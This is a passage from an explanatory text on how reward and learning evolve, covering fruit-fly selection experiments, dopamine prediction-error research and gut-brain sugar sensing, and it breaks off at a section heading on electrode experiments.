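*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) evolved reward functions without this condition. Language models wrote the reward functions as short programs, and a separate learner was trained on each one. A reward function survived if its own learner scored higher on it than any other learner in the population, and higher than random behaviour. This produced a varied collection of skills. On ten new tasks in a card-handling world, a controller trained for 10,000 rounds to switch between these skills did better than learners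 trained from scratch on a single task for 20,000 rounds. But a reward for throwing away every card could also survive if its learner was the best at throwing cards away, because the rule favours goals that a learner can master, whether or not they are good for the learner.

Even in the simulations with births and deaths, programmers decided what could become a reward. Kanagawa and Doya's agents had sensors that already distinguished food, prey and predators, so evolution only had to set four numbers. An animal, by contrast, has to recognise a predator from patterns of light, sound or smell before it can have any inborn reaction to it. Batali and Grundy's agents had less help, but their whole world had 16 states. The programmers also gave the agents their learning rule and the ability to feed themselves or breed, so the simulations leave open Hamidi and Deacon's question of how an animal's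 basic needs arose.

The specific numbers in these simulations, such as a thirst penalty of 0.04, suit one grid and one learning method and have no counterpart in a brain. An inflated score for a neutral state would be less useful to a learner that could tell neutral from harmful. The simulations are better for showing which conditions matter, such as how much behaviour is inborn. When agents inherited behaviour as well as evaluations, the evaluations could decay, but newborns that had to learn everything still depended on their reward function. Real animals fall between these cases. Morgan's chicks pecked from birth but had to learn which caterpillars to leave alone, so selection should keep their sense of taste accurate even if it no longer matters whether they find pecking rewarding.

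Chance also had a large effect. Of five runs with the same settings, three produced mostly fearful prey and two produced mostly fearless prey. Five runs are too few to estimate how often either would evolve, but they suggest that two species could face the same dangers and inherit different reward functions, so a biologist could not work out an animal's rewards from its surroundings alone. The broader prediction, that fear depends on predators, is easier to compare with nature. Kanagawa and Doya mention Darwin's observation that Galápagos finches, which had evolved without predators, were not afraid of people. This fits their simulation, but it doesn't show whether the finches' ancestors lost an inborn fear or had always needed to learn it.

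## Selection experiments: when learning beats a fixed response

Fruit flies can produce a new generation every two weeks, so biologists can watch learning evolve in living animals as well as in simulations. They keep some populations in conditions where learning should help and others where it should not, then compare the flies after a few dozen generations.

### When does learning pay?

Suppose a fly must choose one of two fruits for her eggs, and only one is good for larvae. An inborn preference is right with probability p, which depends on how well the past of the species predicts the better fruit. A fly that tries both and follows her own experience is right with probability q. Learning also takes time and energy, which lowers her success by c. She does better by learning if

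q − c > p

If experience is right 90 per cent of the time (q = 0.90) and c is 0.05, the threshold is p = 0.85. Learning then does better than an inborn preference that is right 80 per cent of the time, by 0.85 to 0.80, but a preference that is right 90 per cent of the time does better than learning, by 0.90 to 0.85. If q is only 0.75, the learner's success falls to 0.70, below even the weaker preference's 0.80. The threshold was higher in the two-plant example because experience there was perfectly reliable.

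According to *On the Evolution of Learning*, the biologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that learning is useful when events change between generations but are regular within one. Change between generations lowers p, and regularity within a lifetime raises q. If surroundings never change, an inborn response can do as well without the drawbacks of learning, and if they change at random from one moment to the next, there is nothing to learn.

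The threshold shifts in favour of learning when conditions change for the whole population at once, because numbers of offspring multiply over the generations and one bad generation reduces all the later ones. Suppose an individual leaves three surviving offspring if it chooses correctly and one if it doesn't. Carriers of a fixed preference that is right in 85 per cent of generations average 2.7 offspring, but in the long run they multiply by only about 2.54 per generation. If 90 per cent of learners choose correctly in every generation, they average 2.8 offspring, or 2.66 if learning reduces that number by 5 per cent. Even with that reduction, the learners multiply faster in the long run than carriers of the fixed preference, although their simple average is lower.

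### Changing what the past predicts

Comparing species is a poor way to test this because researchers have to assume facts about the evolutionary past that are often unknowable, as Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) instead controlled two variables over 30 generations of flies: how consistently the same action was best, and how reliably a fly's own experience indicated which action was best. Dunlap-Lehtilä's (2009) dissertation on this work, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, reports that the two variables together determined when learning evolved. This supports the condition above over the simpler idea that change favours learning.

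The second experiment tested which cues flies evolve to learn about. Rats learn to connect a taste with sickness, or a sight and sound with an electric shock, more easily than the other way round, as *Origins of Knowledge* recounts. Psychologists call this *prepared learning*. It may have evolved because bad food usually causes sickness and not shocks, but such explanations are easy to invent afterwards. Dunlap and Stephens made their prediction in advance. They paired an unpleasant taste with odours and colours, and varied how reliable each kind of cue was. After 40 generations, flies from populations where odour had been reliable learned better about odour than about colour, and the reverse was true where colour had been reliable. UMSL (2014), the university's report on the published study, quotes Dunlap as saying the model had predicted both results.

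Animals therefore inherit more than a reward function to guide their learning. Two flies can dislike a bitter taste equally, yet one may learn to connect it with the smell of the food and the other with the colour. An inborn preference can also affect later learning. Lee (2022), in *The Effects of Overshadowing in Drosophila melanogaster with Experimentally Evolved Preference*, found this in flies that had evolved preferences for where to lay their eggs. The test used *overshadowing*, in which a strong cue reduces what an animal learns about a weaker one that appears with it.

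According to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, the laboratory lost Dunlap's evolved populations when it shut during the pandemic, so nobody can retest them. It is planning new experiments.

### Breeding better learners

Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* describes an experiment that he and Frederic Mery published in 2002. They gave flies two jellies to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one jelly also contained bitter quinine. The flies then got fresh jellies without quinine, and the researchers bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They switched the bitter flavour every generation, so an inborn preference for either fruit would have been right only half the time.

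The experiment used eight selected and eight control populations, each with 150 adults per generation. At first the flies showed no detectable learning in this test. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies clearly avoided the flavour that had been bitter. Mery and Kawecki estimated that by the twenty-third generation, better learning gave the selected flies a 15 per cent fitness advantage over the control flies under these conditions.

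The control flies also learned, but more slowly. Selected flies changed their preference after one 45-minute session with quinine, while control flies needed three to five. After seven sessions the two groups did equally well. Selected flies also remembered for at least three hours, whereas control flies showed no effect after two hours. The selected flies were also better at learning to avoid an odour that came with violent shaking, so the improvement wasn't specific to fruit or bitterness.

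The flies' dislike of quinine hardly changed. Even in the first generation they laid less than 2 per cent of their eggs on jelly that contained it. Quinine at this strength kills larvae, so the taste was already a good guide to fitness. Selection made the flies learn faster from an evaluator they already had, which fits Hinton and Nowlan's point that the ability to recognise success has to come first.

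Competition for mates may also favour learning. Kawecki cites a 21-generation experiment by Reif and colleagues, in which males were better at learning to recognise unreceptive females if the sexes spent two weeks together in each generation instead of 18 hours. The New York Times (2014) reported another experiment, in which flies from monogamous populations were much worse at learning to avoid a dangerous smell than flies from polygamous ones.

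### A test that selected the wrong trait

Some attempts to breed better learners have failed. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* reports no detectable response to selection for learning. Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe the most recent attempt in *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*. They trained flies to associate one of two odours with sugar, then had them climb into a forked maze and choose between the odours, once straight after training and again four hours later. Only flies that chose correctly both times could breed.

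After ten generations, 52 per cent of the selected flies that made a first choice chose correctly, compared with 51 per cent of the control flies. In the memory test the selected flies scored 54 per cent and the control flies 59 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The experiment had instead produced better climbers, with 75 per cent of the selected flies leaving the starting chamber in the first test, compared with 52 per cent of the control flies.

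The test was a proxy for learning, and its failure fits the pattern John and colleagues describe. A fly that climbed and then chose at random had a one in four chance of passing both rounds, while a good learner that stayed at the bottom had no chance. Selection also had far more inherited variation to act on in climbing than in learning or memory. In the strains that founded the population, genetic differences accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in first-round climbing, but only 7 per cent of the variation in learning and 10 per cent in memory. Hamlin and colleagues suggest that stronger selection might still improve learning.

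### What learning costs

If flies can evolve to learn much better within a few dozen generations, it is odd that they had not already done so in nature. Kawecki's explanation is that better learning reduces fitness in other ways.

He and Mery tested this in 2003 by putting ten eggs from a selected or control population in a vial with ten eggs from a white-eyed strain. When food was scarce, control flies made up about 80 per cent of the survivors in their vials, and selected flies about 55 per cent in theirs. With plenty of food there was no difference. Inbreeding could have weakened the selected flies, so the researchers crossed the selected populations with one another. The offspring competed just as poorly, which makes inbreeding an unlikely cause. The larvae had not yet faced the learning task, so the ability made them poorer competitors for scarce food whether or not they would ever use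 it.

Using the ability has a further drawback. In another of their experiments, flies that faced a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than flies under similar conditions with nothing to learn.

Flies from the selected populations also had shorter lives than control flies, by 15 per cent for females and 10 per cent for males. Kawecki thinks this matters little in nature, because flies there rarely live long enough to age. Conversely, flies that had evolved to age more slowly learned poorly, as did flies that had evolved to grow on very poor food. But resistance to parasites did not trade off with learning, so better learning doesn't weaken the animal in general.

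Better learning probably doesn't always do this much harm. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes a similar experiment on small parasitic wasps, which learned to connect a yellow or blue background with hosts for their eggs. Learning improved within ten generations in all four selected populations. *What are the costs of learning?* found no loss of lifespan, fat reserves, body size or fertility in such wasps. But when selection stopped, their learning gradually declined towards its old level, which suggests a small disadvantage that the measurements missed.

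### The Baldwin effect in living flies

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, directly tested whether learning speeds up the evolution of an inborn preference. They used the same jellies, but the best choice never changed. They always bred from eggs laid on orange in half the selected populations, and from eggs laid on pineapple in the other half. Some populations in each half could learn which flavour to choose, because the other flavour had contained quinine for the first three hours. The rest were never exposed to quinine. The researchers then measured inborn preferences by testing flies without quinine.

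At the start, the flies laid 58 per cent of their eggs on orange and 42 per cent on pineapple. After 46 generations of the pineapple regime, the four surviving populations that could not learn still laid between 41 and 43 per cent on pineapple, while the four that could learn laid between 45 and 52 per cent there. Learning had sped up evolution in the pineapple regime, but it slowed evolution in the orange regime, where populations that could learn evolved a weaker inborn preference for orange than those that could not.

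Kawecki proposes that experience changes a fly most when it has no strong preference either way. A fly that already prefers the good flavour has little to gain from experience, and one that strongly prefers the bad flavour may not change easily. An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce both results.

| Good flavour | Inborn share of eggs on it | Share after learning |
|---|---|---|
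| Pineapple | 30% | 33% |
| Pineapple | 40% | 50% |
| Orange | 60% | 70% |
| Orange | 70% | 74% |

Learning raises the better fly's advantage from 33 to 52 per cent when pineapple is good, but cuts it from 17 to 6 per cent when orange is good. Both results follow from the condition that Paenke and colleagues derived, applied to flies whose starting preferences lie on opposite sides of indifference.

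The explanation fits the results but has weak points. Kawecki suggests that flies drawn to the bad flavour may never sample the good one, but in this experiment such flies would have tasted the quinine straight away, so the explanation works only if their inborn liking persisted despite the bitter taste. A bigger problem is that the pineapple flies that evolved with learning showed no detectable effect of quinine in orange by the time the researchers collected eggs for breeding, although every generation had been exposed to it. They did respond to quinine in pineapple. Mery and Kawecki suggest that too few flies may have learned for the test to detect it, or that the response was stronger early in the experiment. They also consider another explanation, that females prefer to lay where others have laid. If learning moved some females to pineapple, those with an inborn liking for it would no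 longer have had to lay where few others had.

The experiment also produced less data than planned, because an insecticide accident in generation 27 killed 14 of the 39 remaining populations. The difference between the two pineapple groups was statistically significant before the accident, but at generation 46 it was significant only when the researchers combined two periods of egg-laying. Later selection experiments on learning have mostly addressed other questions, so the result still depends on this experiment. It is good evidence that learning can either speed up or slow down evolution within one species. However, the evolved change fell well short of genetic assimilation, since even the most changed population laid only about half its eggs on pineapple.

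Flies in both learning regimes also evolved to learn better, although the same choice was always best. This fits the condition for learning, because p measures how often the flies' actual preference is right. When that preference puts only 42 per cent of eggs in the right place, learning can still improve on it considerably, however constant the surroundings are. Learning should stop being an advantage only if the inborn preference becomes nearly perfect, which had not happened after almost 50 generations.

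### Larger brains and longer lives

Learning is useful to flies outside the laboratory. *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions* found that flies in a greenhouse preferred odours they had earlier met with good food. The effect was about as large as in the laboratory. It is much less clear how far results from flies apply to animals with large brains and long lives. A fly has about 100,000 brain cells and a person about 100 billion. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, and in infants the share can reach 50 per cent. A long-lived animal has more time to benefit from what it learns, but it would also lose more if better learning made it age faster.

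The evidence from vertebrates is mixed. *The quick are the dead* describes guppies that researchers selected for large brains. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones on a number task and survived better among predators, but they tended to have fewer offspring. In the paper's own study of wild pheasants, birds that were slow to reverse a learned association lived longer. This result is a correlation rather than the outcome of a selection experiment, and a bird that is slow to reverse an old association is not necessarily slow to learn a new one. Keeping an old association might even help when the surroundings seldom change.

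Kawecki notes that mammals and birds breed too slowly, and need too much space, for experiments like those on flies. The fly experiments tested simple lessons in which a bad taste or a shock followed within seconds or minutes, so they do not show what selection does when an animal spends years learning skills that are useful only in adulthood.

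## Brain recordings: what dopamine signals and where primary reward comes from

Mery and Kawecki bred flies that learned faster from the bad taste of quinine but disliked it about as much as their ancestors had. Recordings from the brains of mammals suggest a similar division. Dopamine neurons help an animal learn what leads to reward, but the tongue, the gut and the circuits for hunger and thirst largely determine what counts as a reward.

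### The prediction error, step by step

Suppose a monkey sees a light and gets a drop of juice one step later. At every step, the reward prediction error is

δ = r + γV(new) − V(old)

where r is the reward received in that step, V(new) is the value of the situation the monkey is now in, V(old) is the value of the one it has just left, and γ is the discount for later rewards. This follows from the definition of value. If the monkey's estimates are right, the value of a situation equals the next reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, and δ measures how far the estimates are from that. The monkey can use δ immediately, without waiting to see how all its later rewards turn out. It corrects V(old) by a fraction of δ and moves on.

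Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and the fraction is 0.2 (invented numbers). The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value stays near zero during the wait for it.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Second | 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.18 | 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| After long training | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
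| After long training, no juice | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

On the first trial the juice is unexpected, and the value of the light rises from 0 to 0.2. After about 20 trials the value is close to 1, and the error occurs at the light instead of the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, there is a negative error when the juice was due, even though nothing happens at that moment, and the value of the light drops to 0.8.

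### Bursts and pauses in monkeys

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this formula with recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Before the monkey learned the task, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired after the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its usual rate at exactly the time the juice should have come. This was more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due. In related experiments, juice that came half a second early or late set off a burst again.

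Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons responded this way. They fired similar bursts for a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, but not for a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth. The signal therefore seems to be a single number for how much better or worse things are than expected, with no information about what the monkey got. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal learning only from this number might come to approach food when it was thirsty, so other parts of the brain probably keep track of which reward is which.

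Even then the match was not perfect, because the neurons also fired at new things that made the monkey turn and look, usually for only a few presentations. The formula can account for this if novelty itself counts as a small reward, as it did for the simulated bird that searched for worms, but the recordings did not require that interpretation.

### Making the neurons fire

A neuron can fire whenever an animal is about to learn something without causing the learning. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether dopamine neurons cause learning, using an effect called *blocking*. If a rat already knows that a sound means sugar, and a lamp then starts to flash together with the sound, the rat learns little about the lamp. In the formula, the sound already predicts the full reward of 1, so the error is 1 −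 1 = 0 and the rat has nothing to learn from. If dopamine bursts act as the error, an artificial burst when the sugar arrives should make the rat learn about the lamp.

The researchers used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the rats' dopamine neurons, so that laser pulses through an optical fibre made them fire. Over about two weeks, the rats learned that a sound meant sugar water at a small port in the wall. Then, for four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and in one group the laser fired for a second whenever the sugar arrived. The next day the researchers showed the rats the lamp alone. Rats from that group spent more time at the port than both rats without the protein and rats whose laser had fired only between trials. The difference was clear the first time the lamp came on, but over all three presentations it fell just short of statistical significance.

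A second pair of experiments worked in the other direction. The researchers trained rats to expect sugar after a sound, then gave them plain water or nothing. The control rats soon lost interest. In other rats, a laser made dopamine neurons fire when the sugar was due. These rats kept going to the port, though less than before, and some of the difference from the controls remained a day later without the laser.

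Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the laser had made the sugar more enjoyable. They gave rats two flavours of sugar water, grape and tropical punch, and stimulated the neurons while the rats drank one of them. Afterwards the rats showed no extra preference for that flavour. The burst had changed what the rats learned about a cue without, as far as this test could detect, making the sugar itself more attractive.

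Later experiments also support a causal role for dopamine. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that switching dopamine neurons off can mimic a disappointing outcome. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw one neutral picture before juice and another before juice plus stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the second picture, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to it.

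### Wanting and liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge argues that dopamine has more to do with motivation than with pleasure or learning. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Berridge and his colleagues removed nearly all the dopamine from the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips at sugar. Berridge says they had lost "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on an animal, but had kept "liking".

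This is strong evidence against the popular idea that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical, and other studies have found consistent results. *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* (Halbout, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) found that rats need one set of dopamine connections to seek a reward when a cue prompts them, but not to collect it. *Mesolimbic dopamine release precedes actively sought aversive stimuli in mice* (Yawata, Shikano and colleagues, 2023) even found dopamine release just before unpleasant events that the mice were seeking out.

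Wanting is less clearly an alternative to the prediction error. In Berridge's account dopamine mainly affects what an animal does now, whereas in the learning account it affects what the animal does next time. The rats in the laser experiment behaved differently a day after the stimulation, so they must have learned something. But they could have learned to be drawn to the lamp rather than to predict sugar from it, and Steinberg and colleagues leave that open. In *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction*, Dudman reports that a dopamine burst of normal size at the time of reward can be enough to make an animal start seeking the reward and keep doing so. A 2025 review, *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, argues for treating learning as the more basic of the two functions. Dopamine could easily do both. Berridge's experiments on rats with almost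 no dopamine don't show which is more basic, because those rats were missing much more than the brief bursts.

### Learning backwards from the reward

In the standard theory, an animal sees a cue, predicts a reward and corrects the prediction. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that the animal instead works backwards from a reward, searching its memory for cues that came before rewards more often than chance would explain. Only then does it use what it finds to predict rewards.

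Suppose that in one hour a light comes on 20 times and a drop of juice arrives 10 times, always just after a light. The backward probability, that a drop was preceded by a light, is 10/10. Multiplying this by the ratio of drops to lights, 10/20, gives the forward probability that a light leads to juice, which is one half. In this theory, a dopamine burst signals that an event's cause is worth learning.

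The two theories predict similar results in most experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the predictions differ. In mice, they measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain where the evidence for prediction errors had been strongest.

In the first test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the sugar grew over time in every mouse. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the response should instead have been greatest at the beginning, when the sugar was a complete surprise, and then shrunk slightly. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were not just slowly discovering that they liked sugar.

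In another test, the researchers stopped giving sugar after a cue that had always predicted it. The mice stopped licking in anticipation, but their dopamine response to the cue persisted long afterwards. Under the simple formula, the cue's value would have fallen to zero, and the dopamine response with it. In a task where two cues preceded the reward, the researchers also suppressed dopamine between the second cue and the reward. Under the standard theory, the mice should not have learned the task, but all of them did.

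One test provided weaker evidence against the standard theory than others did. The cue still led to sugar every time, but the mice also got extra sugar between trials. A smaller proportion of rewards therefore followed the cue, and the dopamine response to the cue fell, as the backward theory predicts. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a related sensitivity. But a prediction-error theory that assigns a value to waiting can also explain a weaker response, because extra sugar makes the waiting time more valuable, which raises V(old) in the formula and lowers the error at the cue.

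Jeong and colleagues similarly concede that someone might fit the formula to all their data, given enough freedom in choosing how an animal divides time into situations, which the formula leaves open. They regard this freedom as a weakness, since nobody can refute a theory that could fit anything. They also say that their own theory contains a kind of prediction error, about how often events occur, and that they have not yet tested it in other parts of the brain.

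### Fewer trials, the same learning

The same laboratory has since found a pattern that the standard theory did not predict. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. One group waited about a minute between trials and the other about ten minutes.

| | One minute between trials | Ten minutes between trials |
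|---|---|---|
| Trials until the dopamine response to the tone appeared | 36 | 3.6 |
| Trials until the mice licked in anticipation | 94 | 8.8 |

Mice that waited ten times as long between trials needed about a tenth as many trials to learn, so both groups took about the same total time. The pattern was the same with waits of 30 and 300 seconds (176 trials against about 17). It was also the same in mice that learned to expect an electric shock, where tripling the wait cut the number of trials to a third.

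This is awkward for the standard theory but doesn't contradict it. The theory's formula gives the size of the error but doesn't specify what fraction of it the animal learns from, so a fraction ten times as large would fit the second group. However, the theory offers no reason why that fraction should grow in proportion to the wait. In the backward theory, each reward triggers the learning, so the spacing of rewards naturally matters.

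### Where the dispute stands

Other researchers question whether dopamine teaches an animal only how valuable things are. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events went together. The rats connected each cue with whatever came next, even another cue with no value, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented a cue just after a reward instead of before it. Rats normally learn from this order too, but they did not when the researchers inhibited their dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue. On this view, dopamine bursts still signal prediction errors, but the errors concern what will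 happen as well as how good it will be.

The original idea has also gained new support. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) proposes a fixed circuit that compares the value of one moment with that of the next, which is the γV(new) − V(old) part of the formula. In people, *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (2026) reports a brain wave that follows positive errors as they move from the outcome to the cue, although a brain wave cannot show which neurons are responsible. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) gives the idea mixed support. It reports that dopamine in one part of the striatum, the larger region that includes the nucleus accumbens, fits a partial prediction error: the reward minus what the animal expected from the stimulus alone, leaving out whatever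 it expected for other reasons.

Dudhabhate and Costa consider the similarity between dopamine signals and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they also stress that dopamine neurons differ and that many show nothing like a prediction error. Even in the nucleus accumbens, dopamine can climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the error should be zero. Prediction-error theory can explain the climb if value rises more and more steeply near the goal. That is a small change, but the theory becomes less convincing as a general account if each new task requires a new assumption. Dopamine seems to resemble a simple prediction error mainly in tasks that a simple prediction-error learner could solve.

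### Why is juice good?

Much of this evidence holds whichever theory is correct. Unexpected rewards set off dopamine bursts, and cues that reliably come before rewards start to do the same. Dopamine dips when an expected reward fails to come, as Jeong and colleagues also found. A burst at the right moment can change behaviour for at least a day. These bursts are also distinct from the feeling of pleasure.

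Neither theory explains why juice is good. In the formula, r is an input. If r were zero for every event, the first error would be zero, no value would ever rise, and the monkey would learn nothing from the light or the juice. Schultz and colleagues list access to a measure of reward among the things a brain needs to compute the error. Jeong and colleagues likewise start from stimuli that are "innately meaningful". This fits Batali and Grundy's regress argument, which requires an evaluator that the animal did not learn. Electrodes and some drugs can bypass r by acting directly on the dopamine system, but in ordinary life the measure of reward has to come from the senses and the body.

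### Sugar on the tongue and in the gut

Sugar is the best-studied case. Sweet molecules activate receptor cells on the tongue and palate, which signal the brain through inborn pathways. The signal arrives almost immediately, long before the body can use the sugar, so sweetness is an early but fallible sign that food contains energy.

de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, asked what happens without the guess. They used mice that lacked the cellular machinery for tasting sweetness and gave them a choice between water and sugar water. Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste* reports that these mice preferred the sugar water within about ten minutes. They never developed a preference for sucralose, a sweetener without calories, although normal mice did. Sugar also released dopamine in the ventral striatum, which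 includes the nucleus accumbens, of mice that could not taste it. In animals that can taste, sucralose releases about as much dopamine as sugar does, according to *Palatable Hyper-Caloric Foods Impact on Neuronal Plasticity*. So a sweet taste and a nutritious meal can each set off the signal without the other.

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, let normal mice choose between glucose and a sweetener, acesulfame K, at strengths they found equally attractive. At first the mice drank both at a similar rate. Within 24 hours their preference had shifted, and by 48 hours they drank almost only glucose, so their choice depended on something that happened after they tasted the two.

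The researchers traced the later test to the gut. Glucose in the intestine activated certain cells of the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut to the brainstem, and these passed the signal to a group of brainstem neurons. Fewer than 1 per cent of the roughly 200 vagus cells that responded to glucose also responded to the sweetener. Cutting the nerve eliminated the brainstem response. The researchers then used a toxin to silence the brainstem neurons that sugar activates. These mice still preferred anything sweet to water, but even after 48 hours they drank as much sweetener as sugar. Artificially activating the circuit could also make mice prefer something they had not preferred before.

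Other studies have identified parts of the route from the gut to the brain. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, identified a type of gut cell that mice need for this preference. The news site Inverse describes an experiment in which sugar in the gut made dopamine neurons more active through the vagus nerve. Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, found that glucose in the intestine quickly activates the front of the brain through the vagus and dopamine. The hypothalamus is also involved. In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, mice that could not taste sweetness learned to prefer the side of a cage where they had found sugar, choosing it 70 to 79 per cent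 of the time. Mice that also lacked one kind of hypothalamic neuron chose that side at the chance rate of 50 per cent.

The body has a similar check for fat. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2022) found that signals from the gut, carried by the vagus nerve, lead mice to prefer fat even when they cannot taste it.

### The check is a proxy too

The gut does not measure energy either. Its main sensor is a protein called SGLT1, which carries glucose through the intestinal wall and also binds a few similar molecules. Tan and colleagues tested one of these, MDG, which the body cannot break down for energy.

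| Substance | Activates the gut sensor? | Provides energy? | Do mice come to prefer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MDG | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fructose | No | Yes | No |
| Acesulfame K | No | No | No |

The preference depends on whether a sugar activates the sensor, not on whether it provides energy. This probably does little harm outside a laboratory, because fruit usually contains glucose as well as fructose, and a mouse is unlikely to come across MDG. But the finding gives chemists a starting point for making a sweetener that passes both tests.

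Such a sweetener might still fail a third test. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* (2018) compared flavours that mice had learned to associate with glucose or MDG in the stomach, and found that the mice liked the glucose flavours much more. Glucose also raised dopamine when it was infused directly into the vein from the gut to the liver, but MDG did not. Tan and colleagues had compared MDG with a sweetener instead of glucose, so both results make sense if MDG is more rewarding than the sweetener but less rewarding than real sugar, with one signal for the molecule in the gut and another for the energy the body gets from it.

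A second route, through the blood, might also explain a disagreement about the vagus nerve. *Learning of food preferences* reports that several groups cut the nerve's branches below the diaphragm and found that animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose. If the blood also carries a signal, cutting the nerve would not necessarily remove every preference for sugar. All of this evidence comes from rodents, and *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* (2026) cautions that it does not establish that children choose food by the same mechanisms.

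Dayan, who helped interpret the monkey recordings, described liking as "an early and editable draft" of long-run value in the title of a 2022 paper (cited in de Araujo, 2023). A sweet taste gives the animal an immediate estimate of a food's value to learn from, and signals from the gut revise it later. Without that early estimate, the animal would have to work out which of the day's mouthfuls had caused a change in its gut or blood.

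### Hunger, thirst and fullness

In the formula, r depends on the state of the animal's body as well as on what it eats. *Sensing Calories Without Taste*, in The Scientist, reports that flies that cannot taste sugar show no preference between sugar water and plain water at first, but start to choose the sugar water after 15 hours without food.

Water is the clearest example, since it has no calories and hardly any taste. The brain contains cells that respond when the blood becomes too concentrated, and an animal in that state will work for water. The rats in the laser experiment could drink freely in their home cages. When water replaced the sugar they expected, the control rats soon stopped responding to the sound. Thirsty rats would probably have kept responding.

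Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, measured dopamine in rats that chose between food and a sugar solution. After the rats had eaten or drunk their fill of one of the two, the dopamine signal for that reward fell. When they were hungry again, it returned to its earlier pattern. The signal changed quickly, which is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, where the value of a familiar option falls only through repeated disappointing rewards. The brain apparently takes the state of the body into account when it predicts a reward as well as when the reward arrives.

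The brain's fullness signals also begin as a prediction, based partly on taste. *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* (2023) found that a group of brainstem neurons that reduce appetite responded as strongly when mice licked sucralose as when they licked glucose. The neurons did not respond to sucralose delivered directly into the stomach, and their response to glucose was more than four-fifths smaller in mice with little sense of taste. A sweetener can therefore briefly activate neurons that curb eating, even though it provides no energy.

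Papageorgiou and colleagues also found that the dopamine signal for sugar rose after the rats had eaten their fill of food. The researchers suggest that this helps an animal forage for a varied diet, which is plausible where one kind of food rarely contains everything an animal needs. The same response would also encourage an animal with many rich foods within reach to keep eating after it had had enough of the first.

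## Electrodes, drugs and choice tests

The brain treats sugar as fully rewarding only after the body detects it on the tongue, in the gut and in the blood. An electrode or an injected drug can bypass all these checks. Russell's guess that a person with such an electrode would probably use it until they died goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s.

### Rats at the lever

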